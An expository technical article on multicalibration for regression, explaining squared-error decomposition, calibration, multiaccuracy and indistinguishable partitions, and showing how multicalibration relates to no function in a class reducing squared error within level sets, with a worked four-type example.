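# Multicalibration for regression: predictors whose squared error no function in a class can substantially improve within any level set

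## Squared error, level sets and what ordinary calibration promises

A regression predictor is a function that takes the recorded facts about a case and estimates the average outcome in cases like it. A hospital might use one to estimate how likely a patient is to return within a month. Multicalibration requires that, among cases that receive the same prediction, no function in a chosen class be substantially correlated with the remaining error. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to protect against predictors that look accurate for a population but are wrong about groups within it. Multicalibration strengthens an older standard, calibration, and is closely tied to squared error, the usual measure of accuracy in regression.

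### Squared error and the best possible predictor

Let x be the inputs of a case, y its outcome and f the predictor, so that f(x) is the prediction. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, as in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023). Any bounded quantity, such as a waiting time, can be rescaled to this range. The range also covers yes/no outcomes, where y is 1 or 0 and an average outcome is a probability.

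The squared error of f is the average of (y − f(x))² over the population. For a prediction of 0.7, the squared difference is 0.09 if the outcome is 1 and 0.49 if it is 0. Weather forecasters call this measure the Brier score when they apply it to yes/no events.

Most of what follows rests on one piece of algebra. Suppose a predictor gives the same number v to every case in some group, and let m be the group's average outcome. Each miss y − v is the sum of y − m and m − v. Its square is (y − m)² + 2(m − v)(y − m) + (m − v)², and the middle term disappears on averaging, because y − m averages to zero within the group. Hence, within the group,

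average of (y − v)² = variance of y + (v − m)².

The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, m. For yes/no outcomes it equals m(1 − m), so the average squared error of predicting v for everyone in a group is m(1 − m) + (v − m)². *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this form for forecasts sorted into bins. The choice of v affects only (v − m)², so the best single prediction for a group is its average outcome.

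Now make the groups as small as the inputs allow, one for each distinct x. The best prediction for each is the average outcome among cases with exactly those inputs, written f*(x) = E[y | x], where E denotes an average and the bar means "among cases with". This f* is the Bayes-optimal predictor, and nothing computed from the same inputs has a lower squared error. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the field, write the error of any other predictor as its distance from f* plus a remainder that f cannot influence:

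E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + E[(y − f*(x))²].

Data contain outcomes but not the values of f*, so we can measure only the sum of the two terms, not the size of each. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with an error of 0.15. Its probabilities may be as good as the inputs permit, or they may be poor estimates of outcomes that are almost perfectly predictable. The difference matters when deciding whether to keep working on the model.

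### An example with four types of case

A small artificial population makes these quantities easy to compute. Each case has two independent features, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so there are four equally common types. The outcome is yes or no, and the probability of yes is f* = 0.2 + 0.4a + 0.2b. Three possible predictors are f* itself, one that returns 0.5 for every case, and one that uses only b, returning 0.4 when b = 0 and 0.6 when b = 1.

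| Type (a, b) | True probability f* | Constant predictor | b-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Squared error** | **0.20** | **0.25** | **0.24** |

The squared error of f* within each type is the variance of a yes/no outcome, which is 0.16 for the types with probability 0.2 and 0.8 and 0.24 for the types with probability 0.4 and 0.6. The mean of the four is 0.20. The constant predictor is off by exactly 0.5 on every outcome, so its squared error is 0.25. The b-only predictor differs from f* by 0.2 on every type, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the unavoidable 0.20, for a total of 0.24.

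How much error is unavoidable depends on the inputs. If nobody had recorded a, the b-only predictor would be Bayes-optimal, and 0.24 would be the lowest achievable error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) stress in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that only richer features or better data can lower the error that remains at f*.

### Calibration within level sets

A level set of f is the set of all inputs that receive the same prediction v. The constant predictor has one level set, the b-only predictor has two and f* has four. A regression tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions and predicts the average outcome at the end of each path, has no more level sets than end points. A neural network that returns long decimals may rarely repeat a value, so one has to use approximate level sets, each containing the inputs whose predictions fall in one narrow interval.

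A predictor is calibrated if the average outcome in every level set equals the prediction there:

E[y | f(x) = v] = v for every value v that f takes.

In an early statistical treatment, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) explained calibration through weather forecasting. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 30 percent, 30 percent happen in the long run. To check this empirically, Dawid grouped the days whose forecasts were close to a given value, which form an approximate level set. In *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) list "reliability", "realism" and "unbiasedness in the small" among the idea's earlier names, from the 1960s and 1970s. They trace the version for general numerical outcomes to a 1996 paper by Tarpey and Flury, who called it self-consistency.

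Calibration lets a person with no other information take the prediction at face value. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and being without it on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9. If the probability of rain is p, the expected losses are 0.1(1 − p) and 0.9p, so carrying it is worthwhile when p is at least 0.1. Someone who sees only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule with the forecast in place of p, even if the forecast is far from f*. With a miscalibrated forecast, the rule could be badly wrong.

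The effect of calibration on squared error comes straight from the algebra for groups, since a level set is a group in which every case receives the same number:

E[(y − v)² | f(x) = v] = Var(y | f(x) = v) + (v − E[y | f(x) = v])².

Calibration sets the last term to zero and leaves the variance unchanged. Take a predictor that sorts cases by b, as before, but returns the overconfident values 0.3 and 0.7. The average outcomes in its two level sets are still 0.4 and 0.6, so each level set has a variance of 0.24 and a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 0.25, no better than predicting 0.5 for everyone. Replacing 0.3 with 0.4 and 0.7 with 0.6 removes the penalty but not the variance, so the error falls only to 0.24.

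The mean squared calibration error, as Globus-Harris and colleagues call it, is the average penalty over level sets, weighted by each set's share of the population. The same weighted average of the variances is called refinement. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) credit the decomposition to Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1972) and describe forecasting as two separate jobs, sorting cases into bins and choosing a label for each bin. Calibration concerns the labels, while the refinement score depends only on the sorting, so relabelling the same bins cannot reduce it.

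### Why calibration does not separate good predictors from poor ones

All three predictors in the table are calibrated. The constant 0.5 is calibrated because half of all outcomes are yes. The b-only predictor is calibrated because the true probabilities average 0.4 among cases with b = 0 (0.2 and 0.6) and 0.6 among cases with b = 1 (0.4 and 0.8). f* is calibrated by definition. But their squared errors range from 0.25 for the constant to 0.20 for f*, the lowest achievable.

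Dawid remarked that calibration is not enough to make forecasts good, because a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain would be calibrated. Foster and Hart give an extreme example in which it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. A forecaster who says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days has a squared error of zero, while one who says 50 percent every day has a squared error of 0.25, yet both are calibrated. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that tests of expertise should use the Brier score.

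Many calibrated predictors lie between the constant and f*. Merging some of the types into cells and predicting the average of f* in each cell gives a calibrated predictor. In this sense every calibrated predictor is a coarsening of f*, as *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) observes in a different application, and the constant is the coarsest. The four types here allow twelve different calibrated predictors.

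They differ in how far their predictions spread. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel prove that squared error plus the variance of the predictions is the same for all calibrated predictors. In the example this total is 0.25, the variance of the outcome: 0.25 + 0 for the constant, 0.24 + 0.01 for the b-only predictor and 0.20 + 0.05 for f*. So the more a calibrated predictor's predictions vary, the lower its squared error. The rule fails without calibration. The overconfident predictor's predictions have a variance of 0.04, but its squared error is still 0.25.

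A miscalibrated predictor can also have lower squared error than a calibrated one. Adding 0.1 to every value of f* gives predictions of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each is now 0.1 too high on average, but the squared error is 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21, below the 0.24 of the calibrated b-only predictor. A constant shift is also much easier to correct than a missing feature.

The b-only predictor makes errors that the calibration test cannot detect. The residual is y − v, the outcome minus the prediction. In the level set where v = 0.4, cases of type (0, 0) have an average residual of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and cases of type (1, 0) have an average residual of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The types are equally common, so these errors cancel and the average residual in the level set is zero. The same thing happens at v = 0.6, where the prediction is 0.2 too high for type (0, 1) and 0.2 too low for type (1, 1). The predictor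 is therefore too high on average for cases with a = 0 and too low for cases with a = 1, even though it passes the calibration test in both level sets.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a starker medical version. A calibrated classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60 percent of them do have cancer, but it could be that everyone in one half of the group is ill and only 20 percent of the other half are. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a lender can discriminate in this way while remaining calibrated, by assigning every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repayment. That figure is right for the community as a whole but hurts the members who are likely to repay.

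Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term grouping loss for the error from lumping together cases with different true probabilities. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, for squared error and yes/no outcomes, it equals the average variance of f* within the level sets. Total error is then the sum of the calibration error, the grouping loss and the noise that remains at f*. For the b-only predictor these are 0, 0.04 and 0.20. Recalibration, which replaces each prediction with the average outcome in its level set, reduces only the calibration error. Reducing the 0.04 requires splitting the level sets with a function of the inputs that varies inside them and tracks the outcome.

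Covariance measures whether a function does so. The covariance of a function h with the outcome inside a set S of inputs is

Cov(h(x), y | x ∈ S) = E[h(x)·y | x ∈ S] − E[h(x) | x ∈ S] · E[y | x ∈ S].

The covariance of h with the outcome in S is positive when high values of h go with high outcomes, negative when they go with low ones, and zero when h has no linear relation to the outcome. Suppose h(x) = a and S is the level set where the b-only predictor returns 0.4. Half the cases in S have a = 1, and 60 percent of those end in yes, so the average of a·y is 0.30. Subtracting the product of the means, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, leaves a covariance of 0.10. The feature b does not vary inside S, so its covariance with the outcome is zero.

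Nobody can try every conceivable h, so the search has to be limited to a specified function class H. This class might contain all linear functions of the inputs, all regression trees of depth five, or every function that a given neural network architecture can compute. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, leave the choice to the user, who may need interpretable models, have a limited computing budget, or believe that a certain kind of model suits the task. In the four-type example, the class of linear functions of a and b exposes the cancelling errors because it contains h(x) = a, whereas a class containing only functions of b does not expose them.

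## The multicalibration condition: testing residuals inside each level set

The b-only predictor passed the calibration test because, inside each level set, its errors on cases with a = 0 cancelled its errors on cases with a = 1. Multicalibration rules out such cancellation whenever some function in a chosen class H distinguishes the two groups.

### From groups to functions

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first stated the condition for groups of people. They fix a collection of groups in advance and require the predictor to be calibrated on every one. This means that among the members of a group who receive prediction v, the average outcome should be v. The groups may overlap and need not involve protected attributes such as race. Membership only has to be simple to compute from the recorded inputs, for example with a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

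They explain the restriction to simple groups with an imaginary auditor who finds, after seeing the outcomes, a group that did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have failed to detect the group's potential, or its members may just have been lucky. With hindsight, an auditor can always assemble a group of lucky people, and calibration on every conceivable group would require essentially perfect predictions, which can't be learned from a small sample. It is more reasonable to require calibration only on groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the data.

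To turn this into a formula, represent a group by an indicator function h, with h(x) = 1 for members and h(x) = 0 for everyone else. The predictor f is multicalibrated with respect to H if

E[h(x)(y − v) | f(x) = v] = 0 for every h in H and every value v that f takes.

Multiplying the residual y − v by h(x) removes non-members from the sum, so the left side equals the group's share of the level set times the gap between the group's average outcome there and v. It is zero only if the gap is zero or the level set contains no group members.

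The b-only predictor fails the test for the group with a = 1 at both v = 0.4 and v = 0.6. In the level set where v = 0.4, half the cases belong to the group and 60 percent of those end in yes, so the left side is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1. At v = 0.6, the left side is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1.

The formula also works when h is not an indicator. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) extended multicalibration to arbitrary real-valued functions, such as a risk score or another model's output. Values between 0 and 1 can represent partial group membership, but h can also be negative or greater than 1. For example, h(x) = a + b equals 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four types. The constant predictor 0.5 has average residuals of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 on them, so the test gives (0 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.15, and the constant fails this test too.

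The Bayes-optimal predictor f* satisfies the multicalibration condition for every H, because its average residual is zero at each x and remains zero when multiplied by h(x).

For any other predictor, expanding the product separates two ways of failing:

E[h(x)(y − v) | f(x) = v] = Cov(h(x), y | f(x) = v) + E[h(x) | f(x) = v] · (E[y | f(x) = v] − v).

The last term is the calibration error in the level set multiplied by the average of h. For a calibrated predictor, this term is zero and the test measures only the covariance between h and the outcome. This is why the 0.1 here matches the covariance of 0.10 computed earlier for h(x) = a.

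### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Multiaccuracy is a related condition that requires only that no h in H be correlated with the residuals over the whole population, rather than within each level set. When h is the indicator function of a group, this means that the group's average prediction equals its average outcome.

| Condition | Requirement | Functions tested | Average taken over |
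|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | E[y − v \| f(x) = v] = 0 | The constant 1 | Each level set |
| Multiaccuracy | E[h(x)(y − f(x))] = 0 | Every h in H | The whole population |
| Multicalibration | E[h(x)(y − v) \| f(x) = v] = 0 | Every h in H | Each level set |

If H contains the constant function 1, multicalibration implies both calibration and multiaccuracy, neither of which implies the other. The b-only predictor is calibrated but not multiaccurate, since its predictions average 0.5 on cases with a = 1, but 70 percent of those cases end in yes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which everyone in a group has a true probability of 1/2 and the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half. The group's average prediction is correct, but every individual prediction is off by 1/2.

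A predictor can satisfy both conditions without being multicalibrated. Suppose f returns 0.3 for half the population and 0.7 for the other half, and a group G makes up half of each level set.

| | True probability in G | True probability outside G | Average in the level set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Prediction 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

This predictor is calibrated, and it is accurate on average both inside and outside G, since predictions and outcomes average 0.5 in each group. But with h as the indicator of G, the multicalibration test gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 at v = 0.3 and −0.05 at v = 0.7. For members of G, the low predictions are too low and the high ones too high, and these errors cancel only when averaged across the two level sets.

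According to Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, multiaccuracy is equivalent to a notion that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan studied in 2009 in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. They showed that for any function, however complicated, there is a simple one that no member of H can distinguish from it.

This condition is also easy to satisfy, because ordinary linear regression satisfies it. When f has the lowest squared error of all linear functions, adding a multiple t·h of another linear function h cannot reduce that error. The slope of E[(y − f(x) − t·h(x))²] at t = 0 is −2E[h(x)(y − f(x))], so E[h(x)(y − f(x))] must be zero.

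Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, found that multiaccuracy alone guarantees rather little. They prove that a multiaccurate predictor's output can be useless for guessing yes/no outcomes even when some function in H has a correlation of 1/2 with them (for a yes/no classifier, this means being right 75 percent of the time). If the predictor is also calibrated, answering "yes" whenever its output exceeds 1/2 does at least as well as the best function in H. They recommend this combination for some purposes as an alternative to multicalibration that is easier to compute, since standard software can produce it. The combination does not remove errors like those in the table for G.

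### Measuring how far a predictor falls short

No predictor learned from data meets the condition exactly, so we need a measure of the shortfall. Write p_v for the share of the population in the level set of v, and Δ_v for the value of E[h(x)(y − v) | f(x) = v] there. Globus-Harris and colleagues compare three ways of combining the violations for a given h:

- K1 = the sum over v of p_v · |Δ_v|
- K2 = the sum over v of p_v · Δ_v²
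- K∞ = the largest value of p_v · |Δ_v|

A predictor f is α-approximately multicalibrated if K2 is at most α for every h in H. For the b-only predictor and h(x) = a, each level set has p_v = 0.5 and Δ_v = 0.1, so K1 = 0.1, K2 = 0.01 and K∞ = 0.05.

With m level sets and functions no larger than 1 in absolute value, the measures bound one another:

K2 ≤ K1 ≤ √K2 and K∞ ≤ K1 ≤ m · K∞.

The first inequality holds because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, and the second because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The other two hold because K∞ is the largest of the m terms that add up to K1. An error bound therefore means little unless one knows which measure it refers to. For example, the b-only predictor shows that a K2 of 0.01 is compatible with an average violation of 0.1.

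All three measures weight a level set by its probability, because rare level sets are almost impossible to check. If a level set contains one case in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 cases will probably include none of them, and in that case no test on the sample could reveal a violation there. The drawback is that a large violation affecting few people can add little to the measures. For example, a level set with 1 percent of the population and a violation of 0.5 adds only 0.005 to K1.

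K∞ can also be small despite large violations if a predictor spreads its predictions over many distinct values, each with very few people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn of this "attack" on approximate calibration. Suppose the predictor uses 1,000 equally common values and the violation is 0.5 at every one. Then K∞ is only 0.0005, while K1 is 0.5 and K2 is 0.25. K1 and K2 add up the violations across values, so splitting the population more finely does not hide the violations.

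Recent theory often uses K1. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) defines multicalibration error as the largest K1 over all h in H, and contrasts it with swap multicalibration, which allows a different h for each level set.

The condition also protects small groups less than the original definition might suggest. If a group makes up 2 percent of a level set and its average residual is 0.3, then Δ_v is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead bound the average residual within the group and exempt categories that are too small. Gopalan and colleagues note that the two conventions are equivalent after a change of parameters, but the same tolerance sets a different requirement under each.

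*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for practical use that does not sort predictions into bins. It builds on the Kuiper statistic, which adds up the residuals in order of increasing prediction and takes the difference between the running total's highest and lowest values. The measure weights each subpopulation by its signal-to-noise ratio. In tests on benchmark data, it became noisy without this weighting.

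### Why the size of h needs a limit

Doubling h doubles Δ_v and K1 and quadruples K2. This doesn't affect the exact condition, because a violation of zero stays zero, but it does affect any approximate version. Linear functions, for example, are closed under affine transformation, so if h is in the class, c·h + d is too, for all numbers c and d. The b-only predictor's violation is 0.1 for h(x) = a, 1 for h(x) = 10a and 100 for h(x) = 1,000a. If any function in such a class has a nonzero violation, no bound can hold for the whole class.

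Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore limit their approximate guarantee to functions with h(x)² at most a chosen bound B. Many papers restrict h to values between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1. The choice between these ranges affects the error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* notes that, for classes that include the constant function, replacing an indicator g by 2g − 1, which is 1 for members and −1 for non-members, can raise the error by a factor of up to three.

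Adding a constant d to h matters less, because it changes the violation by d times the calibration error in the level set, which is zero if f is calibrated. A non-empty class that is closed under affine transformations ch + d also contains every constant function (the case c = 0), so multicalibration with respect to such a class includes calibration.

Scaling also makes linear classes easier to test. Covariance is additive, so if every function in a base class has an average absolute covariance with the outcome of at most α, a weighted sum of these functions has one of at most αW, where W is the sum of the absolute weights. Gopalan and colleagues prove this for their version of the condition. In the four-type example, testing a and b is therefore enough to bound the covariance of every linear function of them.

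### Approximate level sets

If a predictor rarely repeats a value, the test has to average the residuals over approximate level sets, which group predictions into intervals of some width λ, such as 0.40 to 0.45.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses a general definition that covers this case. It multiplies the residual by a function h of the inputs and a function w of the prediction:

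E[h(x) · w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))].

Letting w be 1 inside an interval and 0 outside gives the binned test. Setting w = 1 everywhere gives multiaccuracy, and setting h = 1 gives calibration. The weight w can also rise and fall gradually, so that predictions of 0.449 and 0.451 get similar weight instead of one counting fully and the other not at all.

The interval width λ limits how precise the guarantee can be. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that if a predictor's average errors are within α in every interval, apart from very small categories, then replacing each prediction with an average for its interval gives a predictor that is multicalibrated up to α + λ. If α and λ are both 0.05, the tolerance is 0.1. Narrower intervals allow finer predictions but contain fewer cases, so the test needs more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest choosing λ of about the same size as α.

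### Indistinguishable sets and multicalibrated partitions

The level sets of a predictor divide the inputs into cells, and it is possible to state the condition for the cells alone. Alur and colleagues call a set S of inputs α-indistinguishable with respect to H if

|Cov(h(x), y | x ∈ S)| ≤ α for every h in H.

A multicalibrated partition divides all the inputs into cells, and within each cell no function in H has more than a weak linear relation to the outcome.

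This form depends only on how the predictor groups cases, not on the values it predicts for them. The overconfident predictor that returned 0.3 and 0.7 has the same level sets as the b-only predictor. If H contains only functions of b, every h is constant on each level set and all covariances are zero, so the partition meets the condition. The predictor still fails the residual test because its values are off by 0.1. Predicting the average outcome in each level set fixes this and gives what Gopalan and colleagues call the canonical predictor of the partition.

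Conversely, a predictor that passes the residual test always yields a good partition. Suppose the violations are at most α in absolute value for every h with values between 0 and 1, including the constants. By the identity given earlier, the covariance is the violation for h minus the calibration error times the average of h. Both terms are at most α in absolute value, so the level sets are 2α-indistinguishable. Alur and colleagues prove the result this way.

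Their definition applies to every cell, however small. Gopalan and colleagues require only that, for each h, the absolute covariance be at most α on average over cells, weighted by their probability. Some cells can therefore exceed α, but if the average is 0.01, those with an absolute covariance of 0.1 or more can hold at most 10 percent of the population. These cells can differ from one h to another, so less than 90 percent of the population may lie in cells that pass every test. The averaged version requires accurate estimates only for the larger cells. With 20 cells, a target of 0.02 and functions no larger than 1, it is enough to reduce the absolute covariance to 0.01 in every cell that holds at least 0.05 percent of the population.

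The two papers also treat numerical outcomes differently. The average of a yes/no outcome determines its whole distribution, but two waiting times can have the same average and different spreads. Suppose that in some cell h is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the outcome y is always 0.5 when h = 0 and is 0 or 1 with equal probability when h = 1. The covariance of h with y is zero, so the cell passes Alur and colleagues' test. Gopalan and colleagues require a small covariance between h and the event that y falls in any given interval. The cell fails this test because the covariance is −0.25 for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The covariance with y itself is what matters for predicting averages, but a partition that passes Alur and colleagues' test may still hide differences in risk.

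### Two ways a cell can qualify

The covariance is small if every function in H is nearly constant on the cell. Alur and colleagues show that if every h has variance at most 4α², the covariance is at most α in absolute value. This holds because the absolute value of a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of h is at most 2α, and that of an outcome between 0 and 1 is at most 1/2.

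A cell is therefore α-indistinguishable if no h varies by more than 4α across it, since a quantity with range at most 4α has variance at most 4α². For α = 0.05, the values of each h may differ by up to 0.2 within the cell. If every h is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between them, then any cell in which no two inputs are more than 4α/L apart meets this condition.

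Building these cells requires no outcome data, so the same partition is valid for every outcome between 0 and 1. However, the number of cells can become very large. For example, if each input feature runs from 0 to 1, distance is the largest difference in any one feature, L = 1, and α = 0.05, then cells with sides of 0.2 qualify. This divides each feature into five intervals, giving 25 cells for two features and 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, for ten.

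A cell can also qualify when the functions in H vary a great deal within it but have little covariance with the outcome. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with cells in which no straight line significantly separates high outcomes from low ones. The four-type example gives a numerical version if the probability of yes is changed to 0.2 when a = b and 0.8 when a ≠ b. Half of all cases then end in yes whether a is 0 or 1, and the same is true for b, so every linear function of a and b has zero covariance with the outcome. The whole population therefore forms a single indistinguishable set, and the constant 0.5 is multicalibrated with respect to linear functions, although the true probabilities are far from 0.5 for every type.

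Such cells can be much larger than cells on which every h is nearly constant, but finding them requires outcome data. The covariances alone do not show why a cell qualified. The outcome there may be unpredictable from the inputs, or it may follow a pattern that no function in H can detect.

### Why the number of cells matters

A partition with one cell for each distinct input is always multicalibrated, whatever H contains, because every function is constant on a single point and so all covariances are zero. The canonical predictor of this partition is f*, but nobody can compute it in practice because most cells would contain one observed case or none, and their average outcomes would be unknown. A multicalibrated partition is useful only if it has few enough cells for the data to determine the average outcome in each.

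Such partitions exist for every class and every outcome. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan restate the main result of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in terms of partitions. For functions with values between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of ε, the number of cells need only be proportional to 1/ε. It does not grow with the number of possible inputs or the complexity of f*. Halving the tolerance roughly doubles the number of cells, whereas in the ten-feature grid it would multiply the number by about 1,000. The guarantee does not cover cells whose probability is below a threshold γ. With k cells, those exempt contain at most γ·k of the population, so 100 cells and a threshold of 0.0001 would leave at most 1 percent of cases without a guarantee.

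## Why passing the test means that no function in the class reduces squared error by much

The multicalibration condition concerns correlations, but for many classes it is equivalent to requiring that, within each level set, no function in H has lower squared error than the constant v. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove this for classes closed under affine transformations, and each direction of the proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

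Fix one level set, where f returns v, and write E_v for an average over the cases in it. As before, Δ_v = E_v[h(x)(y − v)] is the violation for a function h. Now replace the constant v in this level set by some other prediction v + g(x). Expanding (y − v − g(x))² shows that the squared error falls by

2E_v[g(x)(y − v)] − E_v[g(x)²].

We call this quantity the gain of the new prediction over v. The first term is large when g moves predictions in the direction of the residuals, and the second penalizes any movement. The unavoidable noise at f* is the same before and after the change, so it cancels, and the gain equals the reduction in average squared distance from f*. We can estimate the gain from outcomes alone, even though we can't observe f*.

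### A correlated residual leaves room for improvement

Suppose some h in H has a violation Δ_v of at least α, where α is positive. Set g = ηh, where η is a number still to be chosen. The gain is then

2ηΔ_v − η²E_v[h(x)²].

As η increases from zero, the gain first rises, because the term with Δ_v dominates when η is small. It later falls, because a large step overshoots. It peaks at η = Δ_v / E_v[h(x)²], where it equals Δ_v² / E_v[h(x)²]. So the function v + ηh has a squared error in the level set that is lower than that of v by at least

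α² / E_v[h(x)²].

If Δ_v is negative, the same argument works with a negative η.

The proof does not assume that f is calibrated. It needs affine closure only at the end, to ensure that v + ηh belongs to H. Without closure, H might contain a function that carries useful information but predicts badly when used directly. In the four-type example, take the level set where the b-only predictor returns 0.4, and let H contain only h(x) = a. The violation is 0.1. But h predicts 0 for cases that end in yes 20 percent of the time and 1 for cases that end in yes 60 percent of the time. Its squared error is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.24 from predicting 0.4 throughout.

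Affine closure is a mild requirement. Linear and polynomial functions satisfy it, and so do regression trees, since rescaling the value at each leaf doesn't change the tree's shape. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that adding two parameters, a scale and an offset, makes any neural network architecture satisfy it. The requirement can fail if outputs must stay between 0 and 1, because rescaling may push them outside that range.

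### A better prediction implies a correlated residual

For the other direction, suppose that some h in H has a squared error in the level set that is lower than that of v by at least α. Setting g = h − v in the formula for the gain gives

α ≤ 2E_v[(h(x) − v)(y − v)] − E_v[(h(x) − v)²].

The last term is never negative, so dropping it gives E_v[(h(x) − v)(y − v)] ≥ α/2. If f is calibrated, the residuals average zero in the level set, and subtracting the constant v from h makes no difference to the left side. Hence

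E_v[h(x)(y − v)] ≥ α/2.

This time the proof needs calibration but not affine closure, because the function that improves the prediction is also the one that fails the test. To see why it needs calibration, suppose f returns 0.3 for a group in which only 10 percent of cases end in yes. Its squared error there is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and predicting 0 for everyone would reduce it to 0.10. But the function h(x) = 0 has zero correlation with the error in f's predictions, so testing it reveals no violation. The constant function 1 would reveal one, and a class closed under affine transformations always contains that function.

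Together, the two directions show that, for a class closed under affine transformations, f is exactly multicalibrated if and only if

E_v[(y − v)²] ≤ E_v[(y − h(x))²] for every h in H and every value v.

Averaging over the level sets shows that f's squared error is no higher than that of any function in H. How strong this guarantee is depends on H.

The approximate version is less symmetrical. If no function in H reduces squared error by more than ε in a level set, then every h with values between −1 and 1 has a violation of at most √ε there. Conversely, if f is calibrated and an h has a violation of at most α, that h reduces squared error by at most 2α. For example, a bound of 0.01 on the reduction limits the violations to 0.1, but a bound of 0.1 on the violations limits the reduction only to 0.2.

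### The exact gain

The first direction gives a lower bound on the possible gain. It is also possible to calculate exactly how much the best function of the form c·h + d gains over v. Let ȳ be the average outcome in the level set, and let all variances and covariances refer to cases in it. For any given c, the best offset d makes the average prediction equal to ȳ. The remaining error is the variance of y − c·h(x), which is

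Var(y) − 2c · Cov(h, y) + c² · Var(h).

This is smallest at c = Cov(h, y)/Var(h), the usual regression slope, where it equals Var(y) − Cov(h, y)²/Var(h). The constant v has an error of Var(y) + (v − ȳ)², so the largest possible gain is

(v − ȳ)² + Cov(h, y)² / Var(h).

The first term is the calibration penalty, which we can remove by changing the constant predicted on the level set. The second is h's contribution, which is zero if h is constant on the level set.

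For the b-only predictor and h(x) = a, each level set has a covariance of 0.10 and a variance of 0.25. Since the predictor is calibrated, the gain is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, which lowers the total error from 0.24 to 0.20, the error of f*. The lower bound from the first direction is half as large, 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, because Δ_v = 0.1 and E_v[a²] = 0.5.

The difference comes from the offset. In the level set where v = 0.4, the first proof uses the function 0.4 + 0.2a. This corrects the prediction for cases with a = 1, whose true probability is 0.6, but leaves it at 0.4 for cases with a = 0, whose true probability is 0.2. Adding a multiple of a cannot change the prediction where a = 0. The best fit, 0.2 + 0.4a, also lowers the offset, so it is right for both types.

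In this example, the bound equals the whole gain if we centre h first. The function a − 0.5 has the same violation as a, because f is calibrated, but its average square is 0.25, so the bound becomes 0.04. Shifting h the other way makes the bound much worse. For a + 10 it is about 0.00009, even though the best affine function of a + 10 is also the best affine function of a.

The exact gain does not depend on the scale or offset of h, because h, 10h and 1,000h + 7 all have the same best fit. A bound on the gain, unlike a bound on violations, can therefore hold for a whole class that is closed under affine transformations.

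The second term also equals ρ² · Var(y), where ρ is the correlation between h and the outcome in the level set. In the example, ρ² is 1/6 and Var(y) is 0.24, so the term is again 0.04.

Predictions for a small group can be far off even when the possible gain is small. Take the earlier group that makes up 2 percent of a level set and has an average residual of 0.3. If f is calibrated, the gain from the group's indicator is only 0.006²/0.0196, or about 0.0018. Someone who ignores gains below 0.002 would miss this group's average error of 0.3.

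### One regression per level set

The definition of multicalibration requires a test of every h in H, and H usually contains infinitely many functions. The link to squared error makes it possible to test them all together. Take the cases that receive prediction v, find the function in H with the lowest squared error on them, and compare its error with that of v. For linear functions, this is an ordinary least-squares regression. If the best function gains at most ε, so does every other function in H, and the first direction then gives

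|Δ_v| ≤ √(ε · E_v[h(x)²]) for every h in H.

The b-only predictor needs two such regressions. With linear functions of a and b, they return 0.2 + 0.4a and 0.4 + 0.4a, each with a gain of 0.04. For f*, every regression returns the constant that f* already predicts, so the gain is zero.

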